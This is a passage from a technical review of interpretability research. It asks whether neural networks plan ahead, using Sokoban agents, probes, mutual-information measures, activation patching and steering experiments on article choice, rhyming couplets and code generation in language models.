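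Two further results make it unlikely that the edits just confuse the agent. In the published examples, the decoded map after an edit showed the whole long route, including squares that the experimenters had not touched. Suitable edits also allowed the agent to solve many of another 200 levels with a corridor, none of which it could solve without thinking steps, and random disturbance rarely improves an agent's play.

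The probe's accuracy also rose during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from thinking steps. This fits the idea that the map is part of a planning process, but many abilities improve together early in training.

### Reading moves without a fitted probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a separately trained DRC agent with the same design. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory, where a *channel* is one number for each square, and found that 59 carry the agent's future path. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right. Reading a single channel requires no fitted weights, so this result avoids the objection that a probe may assemble a signal that the network never uses.

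They also measured how well the channels predict moves at different delays. Channels they call short-term predicted moves well up to about 10 steps ahead. Those they call long-term predicted moves well more than 10 steps ahead, up to the end of the game. A third group was nearly perfect, but only for the next action. The code is therefore stable over long stretches but not from beginning to end.

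The short-term and long-term path channels are useful when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, for example when one will go right and another will later go down. Until the first box has moved, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel, and a long-term channel holds the later move. Once the first box has gone, the suppression ends and the later move passes into the short-term channel. This is a small, naturally occurring version of the list whose entries move up, with two places for each square. A probe fitted only to the short-term channel would miss the second move while it was waiting, so the agent would fail a strict horizon-transfer test on exactly the moves it had to store for later.

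Clearing the values that the path channels carried over from the previous step cut the number of levels the agent solved by 57.6%. Clearing the 37 non-path channels cut it by 10.5%, and clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a different action of their choice. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on a linear probe. For the agent's own movement, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but do not cause the action. The decoder's dictum, which holds that a network uses the information that can be decoded from it, likewise mistakes correlation for causation.

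Taufeeque and colleagues could read the plan directly, so they could also study how the network builds it. Some of the network's weights copy a high value from one square to the next in the direction of a move, which extends a path forwards from a box or backwards from a target. These weights encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a model of the game. When a path runs into a wall, a negative value appears there and spreads back along the path, which lets the network switch to another route. In one level, the researchers made the values at the wall positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall.

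This comes close to what Ramsey's challenge requires. The agent encodes a move it has not made, uses that encoding to work out where the move would lead, and changes the plan when it finds an obstacle. A relay such as a row of dominoes does nothing like this. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the main mechanisms in four other networks. But a DRC agent's memory, unlike a language model's, has the same layout as the board, which makes a location-based code easy to learn and find.

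### How far ahead a language model's states are informative

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much a language model's states before it starts to answer tell us about its later decisions. They avoided probes and used *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

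Because the full states contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, they could not estimate this directly. Instead they trained one network to compress everything the model had computed about the prompt, apart from its final layer, into one of 256 codes. They trained another to compress the final-layer vector for each later token into one of 64 other codes. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. In artificial cases with a known answer, the method correctly ranked stronger and weaker dependence.

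The models were small transformers, each trained on a single task. When the task was to continue sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token ahead. In another task, the model received a shuffled list of connections between numbered nodes and had to find a path between two fixed nodes. The mutual information stayed high for later steps in this task. On the shorter paths, the states before the answer were more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first.

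Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but they also point out that the list of connections leaves less uncertainty about the second intermediate node than about the first. Their puzzle design supports this latter point, because only two nodes connect to the goal, while at least four connect to the start. Looking up the goal's neighbours therefore narrows the second intermediate node to two candidates. This lookup could be the first step of a backward search, or the model could do nothing more before it answers.

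The argument from determinism applies to mutual information as well as to probes. If a model decodes greedily, its complete state before the answer fixes every later decision, so the exact mutual information between that state and a later decision equals all of the uncertainty about the decision at every horizon. The measured value can fall only because the codes discard detail. The result therefore describes which information remains after heavy compression, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use the values only for comparisons within a task.

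Mutual information also cannot replace the horizon-transfer test, because it does not depend on the form of the encoding. For the rotating point, the state is equally informative about the output at every horizon, even though the reading direction changes with the horizon.

In a second experiment, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues examined paths that the model did not take. Each puzzle had two correct paths that shared no intermediate nodes, and at least one decoy that started in the same place but did not reach the goal. For the puzzles a model solved, they compared how informative its states were about the unused correct path and about a decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the states were more informative about the unused correct path.

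| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: solved | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

Determinism does not explain these ratios, because the prompt contains both the unused path and the decoy, and a complete record of the model's states would determine both. Something about training makes the compressed states encode the path that works more strongly. But the unused path's last intermediate node also connects to the goal, while the decoy's does not. A model that looked up the goal's neighbours would probably have a ratio above 1 without evaluating a second path. Decoys that end one connection short of the goal would not remove this difference. A better control would connect the decoy to the goal and break it in the middle.

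Sion used a stricter control of this kind in his matched mazes, and his probe found no clear sign of the unchosen branch in Gemma. The two results are compatible because small models trained on millions of path puzzles may well encode alternatives that a general language model does not.

### Testing for abstraction

The horizon-transfer test changes the distance to an action within the same situation. To test for abstraction, the researcher instead keeps the action or outcome the same and fits a probe in some situations, such as when a light signals where the corridor agent should turn, then tests it in others, such as when a tone does.

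The training and test data have to come from different situations. If a researcher mixes light and tone runs and holds out a random fifth, both cues appear in both sets, and a probe can score perfectly by learning what each cue means. If the probe is instead trained only on light runs and tested on tone runs, detecting a green light does not help, and the probe can succeed only by using something the two kinds of run share.

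Partial transfer is harder to interpret. Suppose the agent's memory has one component for the light, one for the tone and one for the coming turn. Each component is +1 for left and −1 for right, except that a cue's component is zero when that cue is absent. Each also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe for light runs gives equal weight to the light and the turn, and it is right in 92% of light runs and 76% of tone runs. If the memory had no component for the turn, the figures would be 84% and 50%. The drop from 92% to 76% occurs because the probe also used the light, so it doesn't show a failure of abstraction. Fitting a probe to light and tone runs together and testing it with a third cue raises the transfer score to 79%, because the probe then relies less on either cue.

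Transfer can also succeed because a decoder relies on something that always accompanies the future action, rather than on an encoding of the action itself. Dong and colleagues' datasets may have shared cues in the wording, and Lara and colleagues' three kinds of reach shared a target and a path, so neither comparison rules this out.

This problem is less obvious when a test changes the language. Suppose a researcher fits a probe on English multiple-choice questions to predict which answer a model will give, then tests it on Japanese translations of the same questions. The probe might succeed because the model encodes each question's meaning independently of language, in which case the probe is detecting the question and not the coming answer. To avoid this, the test should use new questions as well as a new language, and the order of the options should vary so that the topic does not predict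 the letter of the answer. Tests that reword a prompt need the same precautions. A feature for a planned word that also activates in another language is more abstract than one tied to a spelling, but it too may reflect the topic of the prompt.

The encoding in the Sokoban agents is abstract in some respects. The same probe weights can be used to decode an upcoming push at any square, and probes fitted to ordinary levels produced sensible maps in examples with extra boxes or with no agent on the board. But the encoding describes a route, not the route's outcome. When the experimenters added a wall that blocked a planned path, the agent often found another way to push the same box to the same target, and the decoded directions changed to match the new route, whereas an encoding of the outcome would have stayed fixed.

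An encoding of the outcome might exist elsewhere in the agent's memory. A researcher could look for it by fitting a probe on levels with direct routes to predict which target a box will end up on, then testing the probe on levels where the box has to take a detour. In the test levels, the box should often end up on a target other than the nearest one. Otherwise a probe could succeed by measuring distances on the board.

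## Intervention experiments on what uses the decoded information

Changing a deterministic system's present state usually changes its later outputs. To move the two-metre pendulum's position three seconds from now by 10 centimetres, for example, we can add about 0.63 metres per second to its velocity, because velocity has a weight of 0.16 in the three-second forecast. The pendulum does not represent its future position, even though we used the probe's weights to choose the edit and the pendulum ends up where we wanted it.

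In any linear system, adding a vector $\delta$ to the state changes the output $k$ steps later by $CA^k\delta$, so whenever a linear probe can read a later output, an experimenter can also change that output by editing the state. If an edit to a network's activations changes a future action as intended, the activations could therefore either represent that action or only be an initial condition that leads to it. The edit does show that the activations affect later computation.

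We can distinguish the two explanations by testing whether other computations use the edited item. If it represents a future action, those computations should also change in ways that suit the new action. A change elsewhere is not enough, because the pendulum's earlier positions also change, and how they change depends on how we made the edit. The push and a displacement of about 11 centimetres both shift the pendulum by 10 centimetres at three seconds, but after one second the push has moved it 23 centimetres in one direction and the displacement has moved it 6 centimetres in the other. By contrast, if the corridor agent's lamp depends on the coming turn, every edit that makes the agent plan a left turn should light the left lamp.

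### Patching and steering

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose a language model has to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "fright". The experimenter runs it on a line that ends in "fear" and saves the vector at one token and layer, then runs it on the "fright" line, replaces the corresponding vector with the saved one, and lets the model continue. If the second line now tends to rhyme with "fear", the copied vector affected the rhyme. The edit is fairly realistic because the network produced the vector itself, but the vector may also carry much other information from the "fear" run.

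*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the residual stream. *What's the Plan?* computes it from two groups of prompts, such as lines that rhyme with "sick" and lines that rhyme with "pain". If $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average activations of the groups at one token and layer, the steering vector is

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1).$$

Researchers can also steer with *features*, which they obtain from an auxiliary network called a transcoder. The transcoder imitates the part of a layer that processes each token separately. It turns the input $h$ of that part into a much longer list of numbers $z$ and reconstructs the output from the list:

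$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} \approx W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training keeps most of the numbers in $z$ at zero, so each one, called a feature, tends to respond to a single concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. To edit a feature, they change $z$ to $z'$ and add $W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z)$ to the layer's output. Unlike probes, features are not fitted to the model's future output. A "rabbit" feature gets its label because it responds to rabbits in ordinary text, so if it also becomes active before the model writes "rabbit", its label is independent evidence of what it encodes.

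### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a language model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word or concept meets two conditions. The first, *forward planning*, is that the representation causes the model to write that word at some point after the next token. The second, *backward planning*, is that it also causes the model to write earlier words that *license* the later word, meaning they create a context where it fits.

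In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model may already have an active "Austin" feature at the word "Texas". If removing the feature stops the model from writing "Austin", the feature meets the first condition. It probably does not meet the second, because a model can predict "is" without knowing which city comes next.

Forward planning alone does not distinguish a representation from an initial condition, since a pendulum's velocity also causes its later position. Backward planning is a form of reuse, because the computation that selects an earlier word uses information about a later one.

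An edit can change both an earlier word and a later word without the earlier one depending on the later one. If an experimenter changes the subject of a text from hospitals to courts, the model may write "judge" in the middle of a sentence and "lawyer" at the end because both suit the subject. Articles provide a harder test because "lawyer" and "attorney" mean almost the same thing but take different articles, "a" and "an".

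### Articles that suit a coming noun

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an", because the natural answer is "accountant". All five usually chose "a" when it was correct. Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always chose "a".

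In the larger models, features for the coming noun were often active before the article. Setting these features to zero in cases a model had answered correctly lowered the probability of "an". Multiplying them by five in cases a model had answered incorrectly raised it sharply, but multiplying randomly chosen active features did not help. None of these edits had much effect when the correct article was "a", probably because a model can choose the more common article by default.

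An "accountant" feature might directly make "an" more likely, without any computation about which article is needed. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so the noun features act largely through other features, including ones that promote a particular article. Features for different nouns thus influence the choice between "a" and "an" according to which article each noun takes, as one would expect from reuse.

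A second task makes it less plausible that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. The prompt describes five dogs, four of which leave, and the model has to write "there is 1". Qwen-3's smaller models often wrote "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb. When the experimenters supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, whereas the 14-billion-parameter model often changed the number to agree with the verb.

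However, the mechanism is not general. In Spanish, the models had few features for the upcoming noun, and editing them had little effect on whether the models chose "el" or "la". Chinese uses different measure words for different kinds of object, similar to "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". For ten Chinese sentences, the experimenters replaced the features for one upcoming noun with those for another. The smallest model then produced the new noun's measure word in about 20% of cases, and the most successful model did so in 52%.

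Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the choice between "a" and "an" in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They first fitted a linear classifier to the fixed vectors that each model uses for the tokens in its vocabulary, to distinguish tokens that begin with a vowel sound from those that begin with a consonant sound. They trained it on tokens whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". On exceptions such as "hour" and "university", the classifier was right in 129 of 132 cases across the three models, so it had found a direction that encodes sound and not just spelling.

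They then invented tokens by drawing random vectors with the same statistics as real ones, put each token in a Chinese sentence, and had the models translate it into English. Moving the token's vector along the sound direction changed whether "a" or "an" was more likely before it. The invented tokens were not in the models' training data, so the models could not have memorized an article for each one.

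In the last experiment, which used ordinary text, a linear map predicted the word after an article ("a" or "an") from the model's state just before the article. In late layers, the correct word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. Kim and Lee used this map in reverse to find the direction in that state corresponding to the coming word's sound. Editing that direction switched the model's article in 84% to 90% of cases at the most effective layers.

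This result is weaker evidence of reuse than it seems. A model that is about to write "an" will next write a word that begins with a vowel sound, so the map could predict the sound from the chosen article. The reversed map might then find the article choice itself, and editing that choice would change the article without changing any forecast of the noun. The edits worked best in late layers, where the choice of article is probably already present, which makes this concern more serious. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they infer the mechanism through a probe and have not identified the exact computation.

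These small models seem to do better than Qwen-3's small models, but Kim and Lee studied only successes, keeping just the passages in which the model's first choice matched both the article and the following word. Hanna and Ameisen found that their mid-sized models also had many more noun features active when the models correctly chose "an" than when they failed.

### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

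An article comes just before its noun, or a few words before it if adjectives intervene. A rhyming couplet allows a test over a longer distance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

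The experimenters traced which features contributed to "rabbit" and found important ones at the line break before the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two words that rhyme with it, "rabbit" and "habit". When the experimenters suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model ended the line with that word although it doesn't rhyme. Of the tokens they tried, this edit had an effect only at the line break.

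The change from "rabbit" to "habit" is more informative than a change of rhyme would be, because a stored rhyme sound could be just a memory of the first line, like the corridor agent's memory of a green light. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so the first line's sound cannot determine which of them the model will write. The feature the experimenters suppressed distinguishes between these two possible outputs.

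The words before the rhyme changed as well. "Like a starving" leads up to an animal and "a powerful" leads up to a habit, so the example also seems to show backward planning. Word association may partly explain this, since a "rabbit" feature could make "starving" more likely regardless of the line's last word, but it is a weaker explanation for the switch from a comparison to a plain statement.

The "green" feature responds to the word in many contexts, including misspellings, so it is also somewhat abstract. Hanna and Ameisen similarly found that their models' planning features respond to the noun in general, not only when it is upcoming.

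Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as proofs that such mechanisms exist, not as estimates of how common they are. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Their tools might have missed such features in the other poems, or the model might not always plan. Across all the tasks, the method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

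### Whether a new rhyme changes the rest of the line

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in Qwen-3 with 985 opening lines. The larger models completed a couplet with a perfect rhyme more than half the time. They then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. With this intervention, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a success rate of about 60% without it. The models therefore met the first condition, forward planning.

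The edit also changed the words before the rhyme. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the edited line diverged from the original earlier than a line randomly sampled at a temperature of 1.0 did. To test whether the new words suited the new rhyme, the experimenters removed the last word from both the original and the edited line, then had the model fill it in while they continued to steer towards the new rhyme. If the new words suited the rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after the edited line, but it did so about equally often after both.

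The words changed without favouring the new rhyme, much as pushing a pendulum changes the positions it passes through on the way to a later one. Hanna and Ameisen propose a simpler mechanism, in which the model begins the second line with little preparation. Near the end of the line, certain features make it attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Strengthening these features early in the line made the larger models produce a rhyming word more than two words sooner than usual. When the features were suppressed, the models rhymed less than 20% of the time, even on couplets they had previously completed correctly.

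They did find signs of planning over shorter distances. For example, a feature that promotes "night" could produce the whole phrase "in the night" when they activated it in a simple story. But in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of such edits produced the promoted word in a coherent sentence with suitable words before it.

*What's the Plan?* reaches a more positive conclusion from experiments on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen3 family. The experimenters used ten groups of rhyming words and steered the model from one group to another at the end of the first line. Gemma2 9B normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

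One experiment tested backward planning by removing the first line and the last word of the second line, then asking the model to supply the missing word without steering. If the rest of the second line had prepared for a rhyme, the model should have produced a word from the right group more often than chance. Every model did this with its normal lines. With steered lines, the models produced words from the new group about as often as they produced words from the original group with normal lines.

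The two results conflict, possibly because the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so any help from the middle of the second line had to add to an already strong push towards the new rhyme. The other test removed both influences, so it may detect weaker preparation.

It may also detect something other than preparation. A line that follows an opening about night will probably mention darkness or stars, and these words make "light" more likely even if the model never planned it. A steering vector built from lines that end in "light", "night" and "sight" may encode some of the words' meaning as well as their sound, so it could shift the subject of the whole line. The sound features in the Qwen-3 experiment probably encode less meaning.

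The experimenters also steered the models at the end of questions. In all 23 models, steering the expected answer from "eye" to "heart" shifted the article from "an" towards "a". The edit may change the model's record of the question rather than a stored answer, but the model still has to use something about the coming noun to choose its article. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models reuse such information, but weaker evidence that the edited vector is what they reuse.

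### A rhyme that probes find and most models do not use

Many models carry information about the coming rhyme at the line break without relying on it there. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word a model would write. In the largest model of each family they studied, the probe at the line break was much more accurate than the one at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the largest difference in accuracy rose from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

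They then patched activations between pairs of lines with similar meanings but different last words, such as "fright" and "fear". They used five pairs of prompts, with 20 continuations per pair. The table shows how often the model switched to the other line's rhyme when they patched every layer at one token.

| Model | Patch at the last word of the line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
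| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B. When Ma and Rui patched a single layer, the effect was largest at layer 33, where 63% of continuations switched rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). Patching the last word worked well in this model's early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, about where patching the line break began to work. The model thus seems to copy the rhyme information from the last word to the line break.

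Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, which copy information between tokens. Patching only the route through these five heads switched the rhyme in 57% of continuations, while patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

In the other models, the line break probably contains rhyme information because attention gathers information from earlier tokens, whether or not anything later uses it. Ma and Rui offer this as one possible explanation for high probe accuracy. Their result is a clear counterexample to the decoder's dictum, and it comes from networks where the experimenters could record every activation exactly.

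Success at the last word is less remarkable because, in the earliest layers, the vector there mainly encodes the word itself. Replacing it is almost the same as changing the prompt, which would change the rhyme in any model that can rhyme.

Even the positive result in Gemma-3-27B shows only that the line break affects the later rhyme. The copied information could be the sound of the word the model has just read, which the next rhyme must match. Edits that choose between "rabbit" and "habit", which rhyme with each other, avoid this problem. Ma and Rui also did not measure whether the rest of the line suited the new rhyme. Their word pairs would suit this test, because "fright" and "fear" are so close in meaning that the subject of the line should change little.

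*What's the Plan?* likewise found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma2 9B. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried much of the effect. Copying only their steered outputs into an unsteered run recovered 59% to 93% of the change in the model's preferences at the tested point in each of four couplets. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affected the model's preferences only at certain points, usually near the end of the second line. This is consistent with the model retrieving stored rhyme information when it becomes relevant, which could be too late to shape most of the line.

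### Decodable animals

Dong and colleagues' probes, which predict the animal a model will introduce into a story, can also be used to test whether decoded information has any effect. Hanna and Ameisen ran a version of this experiment with opening sentences from children's stories. They kept the cases in which the model introduced one of its four most common animals and trained a small nonlinear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at almost every layer.

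They then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and copied the activations at the last token, in every layer, from one prompt (the source) to the other. If the model relied on the information there, it should have introduced the source prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested. In more than 70% of cases the original animal did not change, although the first token after the patch always came from the source prompt.

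The last token's activations were therefore not an important part of the initial condition for the animal, at least not by themselves. The model could still get information about the opening sentence from the unchanged vectors at earlier tokens. Hanna and Ameisen also note that the animal may depend on several features, and an experimenter would have to edit all of them.

They also doubt that the task requires a plan. In one story the model wrote that "a small, curious fox" darted into a garage, but a kitten or a squirrel would have fitted equally well. No earlier word has to suit the animal, so an experimenter cannot use this task to look for backward planning.

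### Planning in computer code

Nainani and colleagues built a partly automated test for planning. A feature passes the first part, *future-token encoding*, if it directly promotes a token that the model will write later. It passes the second part, *precursor influence*, if suppressing it at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one other token before the future token, and removes the future token from the output. They classify the model as planning if one feature passes both parts, and as improvising if a feature matters only just before the model writes the token.

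Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features passed both parts of the test. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the final word, so this small model apparently improvised its rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned ahead.

In programming tasks, the same model sometimes passed. In one task, it had to sort pairs of values by the second value, which has index 1 in Python because counting starts at 0. A feature that promotes "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the experimenters suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1", and produced a program that failed its test. In another task, suppressing a feature for "sort" made the model begin with a different method, which also failed.

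The comma example fits backward planning well, because the comma allows the rule in which "1" will appear to follow. But the definition does not require the earlier token to prepare for the later one in this way. Because the model reads its own output, disturbing the next token can easily change later tokens and remove the target. A pendulum would satisfy something close to precursor influence. The definition therefore depends on the feature's label to connect the disturbance to a particular future token.

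That label is doubtful in a third example. The model wrote a formula containing the term $n+2$, and the earliest feature that counted as planning for the "2" was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description. A model can do little to work out a formula in one layer, so the feature may respond to something else in the prompt that happens to promote the same digit. A better test than suppression would be to strengthen a feature for a different number and check whether the model writes a suitable new formula.

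### What edits can miss or create

Small samples limit several of these results. The interval for Gemma-3-27B is wide because success rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the five prompt pairs. Twenty continuations from one pair are weak evidence of how the model handles other rhymes.

A different problem arises if a model stores the same information at two tokens and can use either. Changing one may then have no effect, even though the model normally uses both. *What's the Plan?* suggests that some information flows around an edited line break directly from the last word, which would explain why steering at the line break is somewhat less effective. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B might use the line break only as a backup. An experimenter could test this by patching the last word while keeping the line break's original activations. If the line break is a backup, the model should still produce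 some of the original rhymes.

If an experimenter replaces a deterministic model's complete state with the state from another run, the rest of the output must match that run whatever the state represents, so the match does not show how the model uses the decoded information. An edit must be smaller to distinguish between explanations, but a smaller edit is more likely to miss a redundant copy of the information.

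Edits can also create effects that would not occur naturally. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied rhyme features by 7 and by −3, which may push a network into states it never reaches by itself. They found that steering too strongly could force a word into a sentence where it made no sense, or make the model write only that word. Nainani and colleagues exclude a feature if suppressing it produces nonsense, because such output is poor evidence that the feature belonged to a plan.

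In the patching experiments, control edits that replaced the last word's vector with zeros or with a vector from an unrelated sentence rarely produced the target rhyme, so the effect depends on what the copied vector contains. Ma and Rui still leave open whether Gemma-3-27B uses the information at the line break in normal runs or responds only when someone inserts new information there. Removing information from a normal run can address this question more directly than inserting it. For instance, the probability of "an" fell after researchers zeroed the noun features, which suggests that the models had been using them.

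A defender of representation may also reply that a system need not use everything it represents. A person can know a telephone number without dialling it, and a model may represent a rhyme at the line break without using it in this couplet. The reply is reasonable if the information can be used in some other way, as the number can when somebody asks for it. Researchers could test this by asking the model to name its rhyme before it writes the line, then checking whether a patch at the line break changes its answer.

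The results so far suggest that models may be unable to use information for one purpose even when they use it for another. When Kim and Lee asked their models whether an invented word began with a vowel sound, moving the word along the direction that controls the choice between "a" and "an" had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. The models used the sound to choose an article but apparently could not report it. If researchers find no task in which a model uses the rhyme information at the line break, calling that information a representation would add little beyond saying that a probe can decode it.
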